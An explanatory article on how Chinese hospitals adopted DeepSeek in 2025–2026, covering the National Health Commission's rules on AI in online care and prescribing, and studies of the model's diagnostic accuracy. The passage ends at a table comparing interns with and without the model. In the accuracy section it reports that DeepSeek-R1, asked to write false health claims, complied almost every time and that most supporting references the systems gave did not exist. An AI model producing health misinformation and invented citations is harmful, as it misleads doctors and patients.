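# China's National Health Commission and generative AI in hospitals after DeepSeek

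## How DeepSeek spread through Chinese hospitals in 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to answer questions and draft documents. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, free to download, modify and use commercially. Within five months, several hundred Chinese hospitals had announced that they were using it for tasks ranging from drafting medical records to suggesting diagnoses. China had no national rule specifically for generative AI in hospitals at the time. The National Health Commission (NHC), the country's health ministry, supervises hospitals and doctors, including their use of AI. Doctors and lawyers have since debated how accurate the tools are, who is responsible for mistakes and how safe patients' data are.

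### Why hospitals were receptive

China sorts its hospitals into three grades. First-grade hospitals, along with community and village clinics, provide everyday care. Second-grade hospitals serve a county or a district, and tertiary hospitals, the top grade, take the difficult cases. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, call the shortage of medical resources a long-standing structural problem. They think AI is most useful in primary care, in areas with few doctors and weak diagnostic skills. According to Xinhua's *AI drives digital transformation in China's primary care* (2026), family doctors in primary care register residents, follow up chronic disease, do the initial screening and keep public-health records, often with too few staff.

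Wong Tien Yin of Tsinghua University and co-authors wrote in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2025 that underserved patients with complex needs could now get AI recommendations. But these patients, they wrote, "often lack the clinical oversight needed for safe implementation" (quoted in The Star, *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’*, 2025).

### What a hospital installs

Medical AI in China had mostly come in dedicated products, such as systems for assisted diagnosis. General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series could do many jobs, but hospitals could typically use them only through the maker's cloud service, which meant sending questions about patients outside the hospital. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* lists this as a core barrier to clinical use. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the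 trained model. With the weights and enough hardware, a hospital can run the model on its own servers or private cloud without contacting DeepSeek. Hospitals chose this approach, called local deployment, largely to keep patient data inside.

R1 was not the first downloadable model. Its attraction was strong reasoning: it works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers, and Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, rate its performance as comparable to that of OpenAI's o1. The low cost that they credit it with is the cost of training. A hospital still has to pay for machines, and the bill depends on which version it runs. Lv and colleagues estimate:

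| Version (billions of parameters) | Graphics memory (GB) | Cost per year (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 50,000–100,000 |
| 32 | 24 | 100,000–300,000 |
| 70 | 40 | 400,000–1,000,000 |
| 671 (full model) | 160 | 2,000,000 or more |

The memory figure for the full model looks too low, because it allows less than two bits per parameter, and the model needs several times as much memory at ordinary precision. Some hospitals also spent more than the table suggests. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025) reports that Linfen People's Hospital in Shanxi province spent 15.69 million yuan on DeepSeek, for a triage platform and a regional computing cluster.

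The smaller versions are distilled, meaning engineers trained a small model to imitate the full model, with some loss of ability. A hospital that reports using "DeepSeek" may therefore run a model about a twentieth the size of the full one. Lv and colleagues looked at 20 hospitals from the top of a national ranking. Of the six that reported which version they used, five ran the full model. In a second group of ten hospitals at various levels, only two ran the full model.

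To connect DeepSeek to patient records, engineers first load the model's weights onto a server inside the hospital network, with software that passes requests to the model and returns its answers. They then usually build a knowledge base of guidelines, drug information and past cases. *DeepSeek reshaping healthcare in China's tertiary hospitals* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) reports that Shanghai Fourth People's Hospital filled its knowledge base with more than 30,000 typical cases and regional treatment guidelines. When a doctor asks a question, a search program finds the relevant passages and sends them to the model with the question. An interface to the electronic record system copies the patient's history and test results into the request. The answer appears in a window on the doctor's workstation, where the doctor can edit, use or discard it. Some hospitals also train the model further on their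 own past cases, which changes its weights.

### What doctors and managers did with it

In early March 2025, 363 Hospital in Chengdu had its system running, connected to its record data and a drug knowledge base but not to the internet. *多领域应用助力提升临床诊断和药品研发效率 人工智能为健康服务注入新动力*, by the *People's Daily* reporter 申, describes one consultation there. Zhu Hongmei, a young general practitioner, saw a 48-year-old patient who had worked for years in Tibet and had rising blood pressure, breathlessness, swollen legs and headaches. Zhu typed in the description, and the model gave altitude sickness as a possible cause, proposed tests and recommended oxygen and bed rest. Zhu decided on a treatment only after she had put further questions to the model and the department's chief physician had reviewed the result. More than 100 of the hospital's doctors were using the model in their clinics each day.

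Drafting records is a less dramatic use of the technology and probably suits it better. According to Chen and Zhang, doctors at Shanghai Fourth People's Hospital enter the key facts and the system completes 80% of the document. The Jinshan branch of Shanghai Sixth People's Hospital put DeepSeek on its physicians' workstations and introduced an AI "pre-consultation", in which patients give their history to a chatbot before they see anyone. *AI+医疗,前景可期更需厘清边界*, by 杨 and 陆, describes a similar system at Jinan Central Hospital. A mother answers questions on a screen about her child's symptoms and medicines, and the paediatrician imports the answers with one click.

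Much of the work is unrelated to diagnosis. The Third Affiliated Hospital of Jinzhou Medical University listed document handling, contract review and quality control as its purposes, and Liuzhou Red Cross Hospital included its office system and supply management.

Most reports of gains come from the hospitals themselves or from press coverage of them. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a letter in a medical informatics journal, cites a 40-fold increase in the efficiency of patient follow-up. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how staff handled follow-up before and what counted as a completed follow-up.

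### Counting the hospitals

The Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-Sen University was the first to deploy DeepSeek, on 10 February 2025, according to *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, a review of announcements by China's top 100 hospitals. The number of deployments then rose quickly.

The smallest widely cited total, nearly 90 tertiary hospitals, comes from the April letter. It probably describes late February, because The Star reported a larger figure for early March, at least 300 hospitals, without explaining how they were counted. The 300 are not limited to tertiary hospitals, so part of the increase comes from including other types of hospital.

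Wang and Zhou give the largest total, more than 830 hospitals by June 2025, and explain its origin more clearly. It is based on a tally published on the messaging platform WeChat and on hospitals' official news, sorted by hand. The accompanying map is dated 3 May, so some of the "June" figure may be a month older. The list includes 445 tertiary hospitals. That is a little over half of the list, not over half of China's more than 3,000 tertiary hospitals, as Wang and Zhou's wording could suggest.

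Two figures published a day apart at the end of May show how much the reported number of hospitals depends on how they are counted. The *People's Daily* reporter 申 gave "more than 100" but acknowledged that the count was incomplete, while China Innovation Watch's *Decoding China's AI healthcare breakthrough* (2025) gave more than 700.

All these figures are at best counts of announcements. A hospital is counted when it publishes news of an installation, whether the model serves every clinic or one office, and it stays in the count even if the staff lose interest. Huashan Hospital in Shanghai appears in Chen and Zhang's table of deployments although it was still testing which version gave the best value. Ruijin Hospital appears there for a pathology model that it built with Huawei, and Lv and colleagues could not establish whether Ruijin used DeepSeek. Companies and hospitals also had reasons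 to publicize DeepSeek in those months. Caixin Global (2025) reported that integrating it lifted the share prices of Chinese health care companies, and a hospital that stayed silent would have looked backward. The tallies could also be too low, since they miss any hospital that installed the model without announcing it.

### How many clinicians used it

Surveys of clinicians measure actual use more closely. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, surveyed 571 medical professionals at 102 institutions across all 31 province-level regions of mainland China. Of respondents, 43.3% said their institution had deployed DeepSeek, but 80.4% had never used it to draft clinical documents. Those who had used it for this mainly wrote progress notes and medical histories. Deployment was reported by 47.6% of respondents in eastern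 China, 29.3% in the central provinces and 23.1% in the west, so it was less common in the poorer regions where AI might make up for a shortage of doctors.

Liu and colleagues recruited through professional networks and online platforms, so the 43.3% figure is not an estimate for Chinese hospitals as a whole. The 80.4% figure covers only documentation, so a doctor who asks the model about a diagnosis but writes the notes unaided counts as a non-user.

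*The “DeepSeek effect” and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence* compared 456 academic critical care physicians surveyed before DeepSeek's release with 372 surveyed after it, all at tertiary hospitals. The share using generative AI rose from 64.7% to 94.1%, while the share with any training in it barely changed, from 13.2% to 13.7%. The size of the increase in use is uncertain because only 25.5% of the later group recalled using generative AI before January 2025, far below the 64.7% in the earlier group. Either the two samples differ or the doctors understood the questions differently.

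Both surveys can be right, because the intensive care figures cover any generative AI, whether doctors use a public chatbot on their phones or the hospital's own system. *Adoption, usage patterns, and perceptions of DeepSeek among medical interns* reports that only about a third of interns at one teaching hospital used DeepSeek, most of them several times a week. Many doctors probably experimented with generative AI, while far fewer routinely used their hospital's own system.

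### The official push, and an order that nobody issued

The NHC had encouraged uses of this kind before R1 existed. In November 2024, it and the national authorities for traditional medicine and disease control issued reference guidelines for AI in the health sector (*卫生健康行业人工智能应用场景参考指引*). The guidelines list 84 scenarios in 13 categories, grouped under four fields: medical services and their management, primary care and public health, the health industry, and teaching and research. The scenarios include an assistant built on a language model that drafts outpatient records, admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries, and a program that suggests diagnoses, tests and drugs to general practitioners. They also include hospital parking and the cultivation of medicinal herbs.

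The document does not instruct hospitals to install anything, and it sets no deadline or penalty. In an interview with 李 in *AI引领医疗行业变革 智能化、精准化医疗时代即将到来*, Cao Yanlin, a health-law researcher at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, called the approach both positive and cautious and pointed to its reliance on reference scenarios.

In its annual Government Work Report in March 2025, the central government promised to continue the "AI+" initiative, a programme to bring AI into every industry, and to support the wide application of large models. Hospitals had already been installing DeepSeek for weeks, so the report cannot have started the trend, but it left managers in little doubt about what their superiors favoured. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* documents that local governments were adopting DeepSeek as well.

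No one has found an NHC order requiring every tertiary hospital to integrate AI by 2025, though many readers outside China have read that there was one. Chen and Zhang wrote in February 2025 that the NHC had "mandated" AI-assisted diagnosis in all tertiary hospitals by that year, but the only source they cited for this was the November 2024 guidelines, which contain no such order. Gradient Flow's *DeepSeek in Action*, which summarized their paper for a technology audience, spread the claim further. Wang and Zhou looked for a policy document behind it and concluded that there was none. Later policy also fits badly with the claim. The NHC and four other bodies set goals for AI in hospitals in the Implementation Opinions published in November 2025, and those goals were for 2030, as Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025) reported.

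Hospitals chose to install DeepSeek, under encouragement and some competitive pressure, and decided how far to test it first. They therefore cannot point to a ministry order when something goes wrong.

### The scale of use by autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, several leading hospitals had their own models, so a count of DeepSeek installations no longer showed much of what hospitals were doing. Doctors at Shanghai's East Hospital led the development of Med-Go, which now runs at 46 community health centres in the city's Pudong district and at more than 30 major hospitals elsewhere, according to China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026). West China Hospital in Chengdu reported that its documentation agent generated more than 1.1 million medical records in 2025 and saved doctors over 300,000 hours. That is about 16 minutes saved per record, which is believable if doctors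 spent little time correcting the drafts.

Primary care has seen the widest official rollout. On 17 September 2026, an NHC official told a conference in Hangzhou that primary care institutions had 19 kinds of AI application in operation as of August, according to Yicai's *国家卫生健康委：基层医疗卫生机构已开展19项智能应用* (2026). A decision aid for general practitioners covered 900 counties and districts in 28 provinces, plus 21 districts in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing. This was about a third of China's roughly 2,800 county-level units. AI patient management covered 578 counties and districts in 16 provinces, plus 14 districts in the same four cities. The NHC's figures show where a tool is available, regardless of which model it runs on, but do not show how many doctors use it or how often.

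In some community health centres, the software has become easier to use. Earlier tools often required doctors to open a separate program, whereas newer ones show prompts in the record screens doctors already use, Xinhua reported in October 2026. Companies are also offering AI health services. Ant Group's health app, which pairs an AI agent with human doctors, had served more than five million residents by mid-August and had tens of thousands of primary care doctors on the platform.

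## What the rules let a medical chatbot do

When hospitals began installing DeepSeek, the NHC's main limits on AI in medical care were three years old and covered only online consultations. The NHC encourages the use of AI to assist doctors, meaning that a chatbot supplies information or a suggestion and the doctor decides what to do with it. In online care, it forbids AI from replacing a doctor, which happens when a patient receives a diagnosis or treatment advice that no doctor has considered. It also has a separate ban on prescriptions that AI generates automatically.

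### The 2022 Rules

Under measures from 2018, only licensed medical institutions in China may offer online care, through their own registered doctors and mainly to follow up common and chronic diseases. The National Health Commission barred online first visits, so the doctor must have the patient's records and confirm that a physical hospital has already diagnosed the condition. Doctors may prescribe online for some of these patients, but every prescription needs the doctor's electronic signature and a pharmacist's review. They may not prescribe narcotic or psychotropic drugs online.

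In February 2022 the National Health Commission and the traditional medicine administration issued the Detailed Rules for the Supervision of Internet Diagnosis and Treatment (Trial), or the 2022 Rules. ChatGPT came out nine months later, so the drafters were probably not thinking of software that could hold a convincing medical conversation.

Article 13 requires doctors to verify their identity before they see a patient online, so that the named doctor provides the care. Other people, AI software and the like may not impersonate or replace the doctor.

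Article 18 limits chatbots, although it does not mention AI. The patient must supply records with a clear diagnosis, and the treating doctor judges whether the case qualifies as a follow-up. If it is a first visit, or if the patient's condition has changed, the doctor must stop the online consultation at once and send the patient to a physical hospital. A hospital therefore cannot let a chatbot question a new patient about a new symptom and then turn the conversation into an online consultation, even if a doctor takes over at the end.

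Since January 2026, two children's hospitals in Beijing have been allowed, as an exception approved by the National Health Commission, to see new patients online in three specialties: growth and development, nutrition, and skin disease. Wang (2026), in *Initial online pediatric consultations offered*, describes the pilot, which runs to the end of the year, as a shift from the existing rule that limits online care to follow-up visits. The safeguards are requirements for the doctors, who must hold at least the rank of attending physician, have three years of independent practice and a year of online follow-up work, and pass the hospital's own assessment.

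Article 21 requires the treating doctor to write prescriptions personally and strictly forbids using AI or similar means to generate them automatically. It also forbids giving a patient medicine before a prescription exists, which rules out selling the drug first and finding a doctor to approve it afterwards.

Article 2, which people quote far less than these three but which matters as much, confines the 2022 Rules to the online care that medical institutions provide under the 2018 measures. The rules do not cover a model that a doctor consults on a ward, or in a clinic with the patient present. Much of the use after DeepSeek's release was of this kind, including the altitude sickness consultation at 363 Hospital in Chengdu. Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers at the Zhong Lun firm, places AI "used in clinical settings" under the 2022 Rules, which is broader than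 Article 2 allows. The two AI bans in the 2022 Rules do not govern ward doctors, but the general law on medical practice still does, and it determines who may diagnose and prescribe.

Hospitals must keep the medical record of an online consultation for at least 15 years and the messages, audio and video for at least three. They must also give the provincial supervision platform access to their data. The Rules encourage provinces to use AI to judge whether online care was reasonable. According to Chambers, NHC inspectors look particularly for first visits and for AI used in place of physicians, and provincial commissions have suspended or revoked licences over repeated violations. Chambers also describes a rapidly growing set of pilots in which AI-generated avatars of physicians deliver initial consultations. An avatar that saw patients online without the doctor taking part would be hard to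 reconcile with Article 13.

### The Hunan notice of February 2025

Most readers outside the profession heard of the prescription ban only in late February 2025, as news from Hunan province. Zou (2025) reported in *Hunan bars use of AI to prescribe medicines* that the province's health authorities had explicitly prohibited using AI to write prescriptions. The notice came from the Hunan Healthcare Security Administration, which runs the province's medical insurance. It covered prescriptions that patients take to pharmacies in the insurance scheme, including those from internet hospitals, which are licensed online arms of physical hospitals.

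To make these prescriptions traceable, the bureau told internet hospitals to send them through the provincial electronic prescription centre. It also told doctors to question the patient or a family member properly before prescribing. *Hunan Bars Use of AI to Prescribe Medicines* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2025) adds that two pharmacists must check each prescription, one at the medical institution and one at the shop. The notice's sentence about AI repeated Article 21 almost word for word. The ban had already applied throughout China for three years under the 2022 Rules, which the notice cited as binding on internet hospitals.

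Other provinces repeated the ban before Hunan did. Global Times' *Banning AI from prescribing medicines aims to safeguard people's health* (2025) reports that Beijing, Shanghai and Fujian had issued similar bans since 2022. This is expected, because the 2022 Rules instruct provinces to write their own implementing measures.

Fujian's version of the National Health Commission's rules, issued in February 2024 for two years, is more precise than the original. It explicitly bars software from replacing the doctor in diagnosis, prescribing or follow-up. The provincial platform checks whether each prescription has a matching consultation and whether the treating doctor wrote it. It also looks for prescriptions for drugs that patients picked themselves and for prescriptions written to match a purchase already made. Hospitals may use software to review prescriptions, but they need enough pharmacists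 to recheck the results.

The Hunan notice probably attracted attention because of its timing. The People's Hospital of Hunan Province had connected DeepSeek to its office system on 16 February. By the end of the month, an average of 1,237 of its medical staff were using the model each day, often to interpret test results or guide medication, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province. The notice did not restrict these uses, so a doctor there could still ask DeepSeek about a dose the same week newspapers reported a ban on AI prescribing.

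Two experts defended the ban to the Global Times. Wang Lixiang, a former head of a military hospital's emergency department, argued that patients without medical training cannot describe their illnesses accurately, so an AI that diagnoses on its own will often miss the real problem. This is a good argument against replacing the doctor, but it is weaker when a doctor has examined the patient and typed in the findings. Zhuang Yiqiang, a former secretary of the Chinese Hospital Association, argued that a machine cannot hold the right to prescribe, and that it would be hard to decide who was accountable after an accident. That is a reason to make a doctor responsible for every prescription, but it does not by itself rule out software that prepares a draft for the doctor to check.

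### Device registration and the generative AI measures

The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), not the NHC, decides whether a piece of software is a medical device, based on what the software is for. Software for diagnosis, treatment, monitoring or prediction generally counts as a device. The NMPA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers only have to file Class I devices with regulators, but they must register Class II devices at the provincial level and Class III devices with the NMPA itself. Diagnostic AI for high-risk uses such as cancer imaging usually falls into Class III.

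A language model does not fit easily into this scheme, because the same model can summarize a discharge note and suggest a cancer diagnosis. Chambers explains that what a company claims for a program can decide whether it has to be registered at all, and describes the classification of language models in hospitals as underdeveloped. DeepSeek released R1 as a general model, and it acquires a medical purpose only when a hospital or its contractor connects it to patient records and calls the result a diagnostic assistant. Both therefore have a reason to call the tool a knowledge base or a documentation aid, regardless of what doctors ask it. The NMPA does target misclassified software for enforcement, but it focuses on diagnostic claims in online marketing, and a hospital has no need to market a tool it built for its own staff.

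The internet regulator and six other authorities issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which have been in force since August 2023. They apply mainly to companies and institutions that offer generative AI to the public. Services that can shape public opinion generally need an algorithm filing and a security assessment. The measures could cover a symptom chatbot on a hospital's public app, but they mostly don't apply to a model that only staff can use on the internal network. Since September 2025, separate measures have required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content. Chambers expects the labeling rules to affect AI-drafted patient summaries and diagnostic reports, although lawyers are unsure how the rules apply to clinical documents.

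China's health ministry also issued a specification for AI-assisted diagnosis in 2017. The Zhong Lun lawyers do not list it among the key instruments for 2026, which suggests that it now carries little practical weight, though it may still be formally in force.

### What the NHC added in November 2025

The National Health Commission (NHC) issued its fullest response to the spread of medical AI nine months after the first DeepSeek installations. The NHC and four other bodies, responsible for economic planning, industry, traditional medicine and disease control, signed the Implementation Opinions on promoting and regulating "AI + healthcare" on 20 October 2025 and published them on 4 November. The Opinions refer to large models for the medical field in general and do not name DeepSeek or any other model, so a hospital cannot read them as endorsing DeepSeek or warning against it.

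The Opinions list 24 groups of uses in eight fields and, unlike the 2022 Rules, extend well beyond online care. Hospitals of the second grade and above should offer patients triage, pre-consultation by software and follow-up. General practitioners in primary care should get help with diagnosis, checking prescriptions and managing chronic disease. For specialists, the priority is decision support in areas such as paediatrics, psychiatry, cancer and rare diseases. Pharmacies should use software to check prescriptions before dispensing them.

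The list mentions prescription checking twice but never prescription writing, which fits the 2022 ban. The Opinions neither repeat nor lift that ban, and they contain no general rule that AI may not replace a doctor on a ward. They mostly describe the diagnostic uses as "assistance". Chambers, however, reports that work plans from 2025 and 2026 confirm a red line under which AI may suggest options and draft text, but a licensed physician must make the final decision and document it in the record. This is probably an accurate description of official expectations, but for care inside a hospital, the Opinions support it only by implication.

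Under the targets, by 2027 primary care institutions should widely use diagnostic assistance, hospitals should widely use specialist decision support and AI services for patients, and developers should have produced a number of models for particular diseases and specialties. By 2030, diagnostic assistance should reach practically all of primary care, and hospitals of the second grade and above should commonly use AI for imaging and clinical decisions. Words such as "widely" and "commonly" leave room for interpretation. One measure of progress in primary care is Yicai's figure that about a third of the country's counties and districts had a decision aid by August 2026.

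Some provinces have set firmer targets than the national ones. In July 2026 Heilongjiang, in the far north-east, responded to the National Health Commission's programme with a plan to put AI diagnosis and patient-service systems in every public hospital of the second grade or above by 2027. The national target for such hospitals is less absolute and set for 2030, and in early 2025 the commission had given hospital managers no deadline for installing AI. Heilongjiang's plan also calls for five provincial demonstration hospitals and at least 20 uses that others can copy.

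### Promises and binding rules

A short chapter of promises covers the "regulating" part of the document's title. The National Health Commission and its partners promised to grade AI products by whom they serve, their purpose and their risk, with standards for assessing each grade. Developers would file their medical large models with the authorities. The agencies also promised a system for testing and validating applications built on these models, and supervisors would monitor them in use and give early warning of problems. The chapter does not specify what a developer must file, who runs the tests or what happens to a model that fails.

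The Opinions call for wide use by 2027, but the system of standards is not expected to be largely complete until 2030. Hospitals could spend three years using the tools at scale while officials are still deciding how to assess them. This order is defensible, because regulators learn from practice and nobody knew in 2025 what a good test of a ward chatbot would look like. Chambers describes "policy first, then pilots, then formal regulations" as the usual Chinese sequence in digital health. But patients in the early years depend on whatever testing their own hospital chooses to do.

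In 2026 the NHC led new rules on data security and personal information in medical institutions, the clearest case by late that year of a promise that had become a rule. Promises on the filing, testing and monitoring of medical models appear not to have become rules. In June 2026 the Zhong Lun lawyers still described detailed NHC rules on the safety of clinical AI as likely to come, and thought the NHC might merge the 2018 measures and the 2022 Rules into one text with clearer provisions on AI. A national AI law was still at the research stage.

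Neither of two later documents creates a filing or testing scheme for a language model that a hospital has installed for its own doctors. In August 2026 a national science ethics committee, rather than the National Health Commission itself, produced ethical guidelines for AI in medical imaging, but they address research and development. The other document concerns medical devices, which the National Health Commission does not control. It is a draft list of points to check in the quality systems behind AI medical devices, on which the NMPA's inspection centre was collecting comments until 28 October.

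### Four cases

The 2022 Rules do not define "replace" or "automatically generate", so applying them to a chatbot takes some interpretation. This section gives the author's reading of the texts, not official guidance.

Suppose a patient opens a hospital's app, types "chest pain since yesterday", and a triage bot replies with the name of a department and the next free appointment. The 2025 Opinions encourage this kind of administrative assistance, and a doctor will still assess the patient from scratch. The bot goes too far if it tells the patient that the pain is muscular and needs no visit, because the patient then has a diagnosis that no doctor has considered. Under the 2022 Rules, the hospital would be letting software replace a doctor online, and for a first-time patient as well. The software would also look much more like a medical device.

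A history-taking bot like the one at Jinan Central Hospital is less likely to break the rules, because the doctor reads the answers before the consultation. The NHC explicitly encourages this kind of pre-consultation. If the consultation takes place online, Article 18 requires the treating doctor to judge whether the case is a genuine follow-up, so the bot may collect the old records but should not decide whether to accept the patient.

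A doctor on a ward who describes a feverish patient to DeepSeek and asks for possible diagnoses is not providing online care, so the 2022 Rules do not apply. The doctor knows the patient, can order tests and makes the decision, so the software assists. This is an easy case under the NHC's rules but an awkward one under the device rules, because suggesting diagnoses is a medical purpose. If the hospital installed the system for that purpose, the software arguably needs registration. The triage bot that only names a department arguably does not, even though strangers use it without supervision. In practice, a tired doctor who accepts the first suggestion every time has effectively handed the decision to the software, and no NHC rule on AI clearly forbids that on a ward.

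The hardest case is an online follow-up in which the software reads the record and drafts a repeat prescription, and the doctor approves it with one click. Article 21 forbids using AI to generate prescriptions automatically and requires the treating doctor to write them personally. On the plain wording, this rules out a complete prescription for which the doctor chose neither the drug nor the dose, even if the doctor then approves it. A hospital could still argue that the draft has no effect until the doctor signs it, so the doctor has issued the prescription and the software has only saved some typing. The red line that Chambers describes, with AI drafting and the physician deciding, gives this argument some support.

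On this reading, the one-click prescription is probably a violation, even though a pharmacist reviews it later. The hospital would be in a better position if the doctor questioned the patient and chose the drug and dose, and the software filled in the form and checked for interactions. Even if both methods produced the same prescription, an inspector could tell them apart from the records required for online care, for example if they showed that a doctor had approved forty drafts in ten minutes without messaging any patients.

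## How accurate the tools were, and how little was tested first

China had no national test that DeepSeek had to pass before hospitals installed it. Most of the country's leading hospitals published nothing about testing it first, and those that gave results did not explain how they got them. Researchers generally found DeepSeek less accurate than the hospitals reported, and about as accurate as other models from early 2025. Hardly any studies have measured whether patients did better.

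### What "accuracy" can mean

The strictest measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's answer matches one that experts have already settled on. The score still depends on the marking, because graders could mark a model right or half right if it spots a patient's heart failure but misses the high blood pressure.

Other researchers ask doctors to rate the answers, often on a scale from 1 to 5. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, the review of announcements by China's top 100 hospitals, converts such ratings into percentages, so an average of 4.5 becomes 87.5%. That figure reflects how highly doctors rated the answers, not the share of patients the model was right about. A thorough answer with one dangerous mistake may still get a good rating.

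Neither number measures the effect on patients, because doctors may already have thought of the model's correct suggestions and may reject its wrong ones. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors used the model with similar patients whose doctors did not, and count missed diagnoses, complications and deaths.

### "Too fast, too soon"

Zeng, Qin, Sheng and Wong gave the best-known warning in an April 2025 *JAMA* commentary, asking in its title whether hospitals had adopted DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". According to The Star, their first concern was hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible but false statements. If doctors trusted the model too much, these errors could lead to wrong diagnoses or biased treatment. More cautious doctors would have to check everything the model wrote, sometimes in an emergency.

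A hospital cannot easily reduce both risks at once. The tool saves less time when doctors check more of its output, and saving time is one of the main reasons to install it.

The commentary also argued that adoption had outpaced oversight. It said hospitals were under pressure from "social media discourse" to install DeepSeek, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Wong later told The Wire China that nobody had clearly defined how to train, evaluate, test and monitor a model in a healthcare setting. Wong considers AI essential for China and led a study in which a model helped primary care doctors detect diabetic eye disease, but fears that a tragic accident would destroy trust in language models and delay their use in medicine by years.

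### What the top hospitals disclosed

The review of the top 100 hospitals, published in December 2025, covered their websites and WeChat accounts up to late June 2025 and found 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 hospitals. Hospitals publicly mentioned an assessment before deployment for 21 of the 58, gave results for 13 and named risks for five. None described its test cases, its method or how it calculated its figures. Yet hospitals intended 35 of the deployments to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatment or medicines.

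Hospitals also had almost no published research to rely on. The first study in the review that evaluated DeepSeek in health care came out on 28 February 2025, and only one more appeared before April. Hospitals had announced 37 of the 58 deployments by 10 March.

The review then compared the hospitals' figures with those in 27 studies:

| Task | Hospitals' own figures | Studies, against a known answer | Studies, rated by experts |
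|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 90–100% | 62.0–88.9% | 75.5–92.5% |
| Treatment and medication | 85–95% | not reported | 63.9–87.0% |
| Clinical documents | 90–97.5% | none | none |

The 100% figure was for recognizing pathology slides that showed no disease. It doesn't measure how well the tool detects cancer, because a program that called every slide healthy would also score 100% while missing every cancer.

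Hospitals may have picked easy cases or published only their successes. But their systems might also be better than the plain model, since many hospitals added a knowledge base or tuned the model for one task. The comparison cannot settle this, because none of the 27 studies tested a system that a hospital had installed. None of them tested clinical documentation either, although that was the intended use of half the deployments.

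Some hospitals may have tested the model carefully and kept the results private. The review questions whether many did, because so little time passed between DeepSeek's release and its installation. This argument is convincing for the first hospital, which began using the model three weeks after R1's release, a period that included the Spring Festival holiday. It is less convincing for a hospital that installed the model in May. An untested model also does little harm if nobody uses it, and in the survey by Liu and colleagues, most clinicians had never used DeepSeek to draft a document.

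### How little 21 cases can show

The studies themselves were small, with a median test set of only 21 cases, and 22 of the 27 used simulated cases.

Suppose a model gets 19 of 21 cases right, which is 90%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracy that fits this result reasonably well, is roughly 71% to 97%. The model could be wrong about as few as one patient in thirty or more than one in four. With 190 of 210 cases right, the interval would shrink to about 86–94%. If a hospital claims 90% accuracy and a study finds 75%, each from about 20 cases, the difference may be due to chance.

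Small tests are even worse at finding rare mistakes. If a model makes a dangerous error in one patient out of a hundred, a test of 21 cases has about an 81% chance of finding none. The interval also accounts only for chance in which cases were selected, and doesn't correct for test cases that are easier than the patients doctors actually see.

### Tests on real records

In *Systematic evaluation of the DeepSeek large language model for clinical diagnostic reasoning*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested a February 2025 version of DeepSeek on easier material, 29 textbook cases from the Merck Manual, a standard medical reference. It scored 97.7% on the final diagnosis but 73.0% on listing the possible diagnoses at the start, where a doctor is more likely to need help. When a case included an image, the researchers gave the model the correct reading as text. The cases are also public, so the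 model may have been trained on them. It still made mistakes. For a two-year-old who had inhaled an object, it placed the object in the right lung, the usual location, despite wheezing on the left.

*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, published in November 2026, used real records instead. Ten hospitals, nine of them tertiary, supplied inpatient records from January 2025, and the researchers selected 50 across 14 specialties. They removed the diagnosis from each admission note and asked seven systems to supply it. Two were DeepSeek's R1 and its general-purpose V3. The other five were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, used through ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. Two specialists marked each answer without knowing which system had written it.

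After the researchers excluded three flawed notes, R1 gave a fully correct diagnosis in 30 of 47 cases, or 64%. The best OpenAI system did equally well and the weakest was fully correct in 21, but the differences among the seven systems could be due to chance. With so few cases, the confidence interval for R1's accuracy runs from about 50% to 76%.

Most of the remaining 36% of answers were partly correct, and no system was completely wrong in more than three cases. Most of the partly correct answers either left out a condition or went further than the evidence allowed, such as calling a benign ovarian tumour a teratoma. The completely wrong answers came from faulty reasoning, such as diagnosing an ectopic pregnancy in a patient with a missed miscarriage, rather than from invented facts. Hallucination therefore did little to reduce accuracy when the model was given the patient's notes.

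Invented references were a much bigger problem when researchers asked the systems to write false health claims and support them with references. R1 eventually complied in almost every case, and the most resistant system complied in 70%. Of the 600 references the systems supplied, 56% did not exist. That figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary use, because doctors rarely ask for this and there may be no real paper that supports a false claim. It is still a good reason to look up any reference a model gives.

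R1 did better at reading records than at diagnosis. It answered 97.7% of questions correctly when finding a fact in a discharge summary and 83.5% when summarizing. The systems often made mistakes with numbers, such as leaving out a blood pressure of 160/100 or treating a normal heart rate as abnormal. These results support using DeepSeek to draft documents, provided that someone reads the drafts.

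The study may understate the accuracy of the hospitals' own tools, because the researchers used DeepSeek's public service, without any hospital's knowledge base, and translated the Chinese records into English first. It may also overstate their accuracy, because doctors had already examined the patients and written up the findings, and because the researchers could exclude confusing notes, which a doctor on a ward cannot do. The study did not test doctors on the same notes, so the 64% does not show whether R1 was better or worse than a doctor.

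### Doctors with and without the model

*Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek with doctors, using the records of 200 critically ill patients admitted to a Guangzhou hospital in 2023. Three interns diagnosed the patients on their own, then again after reading DeepSeek's answers. Senior doctors decided the correct diagnoses.

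| Who made the diagnosis | Correct, out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interns alone | 136 | 68% |
| Interns with DeepSeek | 158 | 79% |
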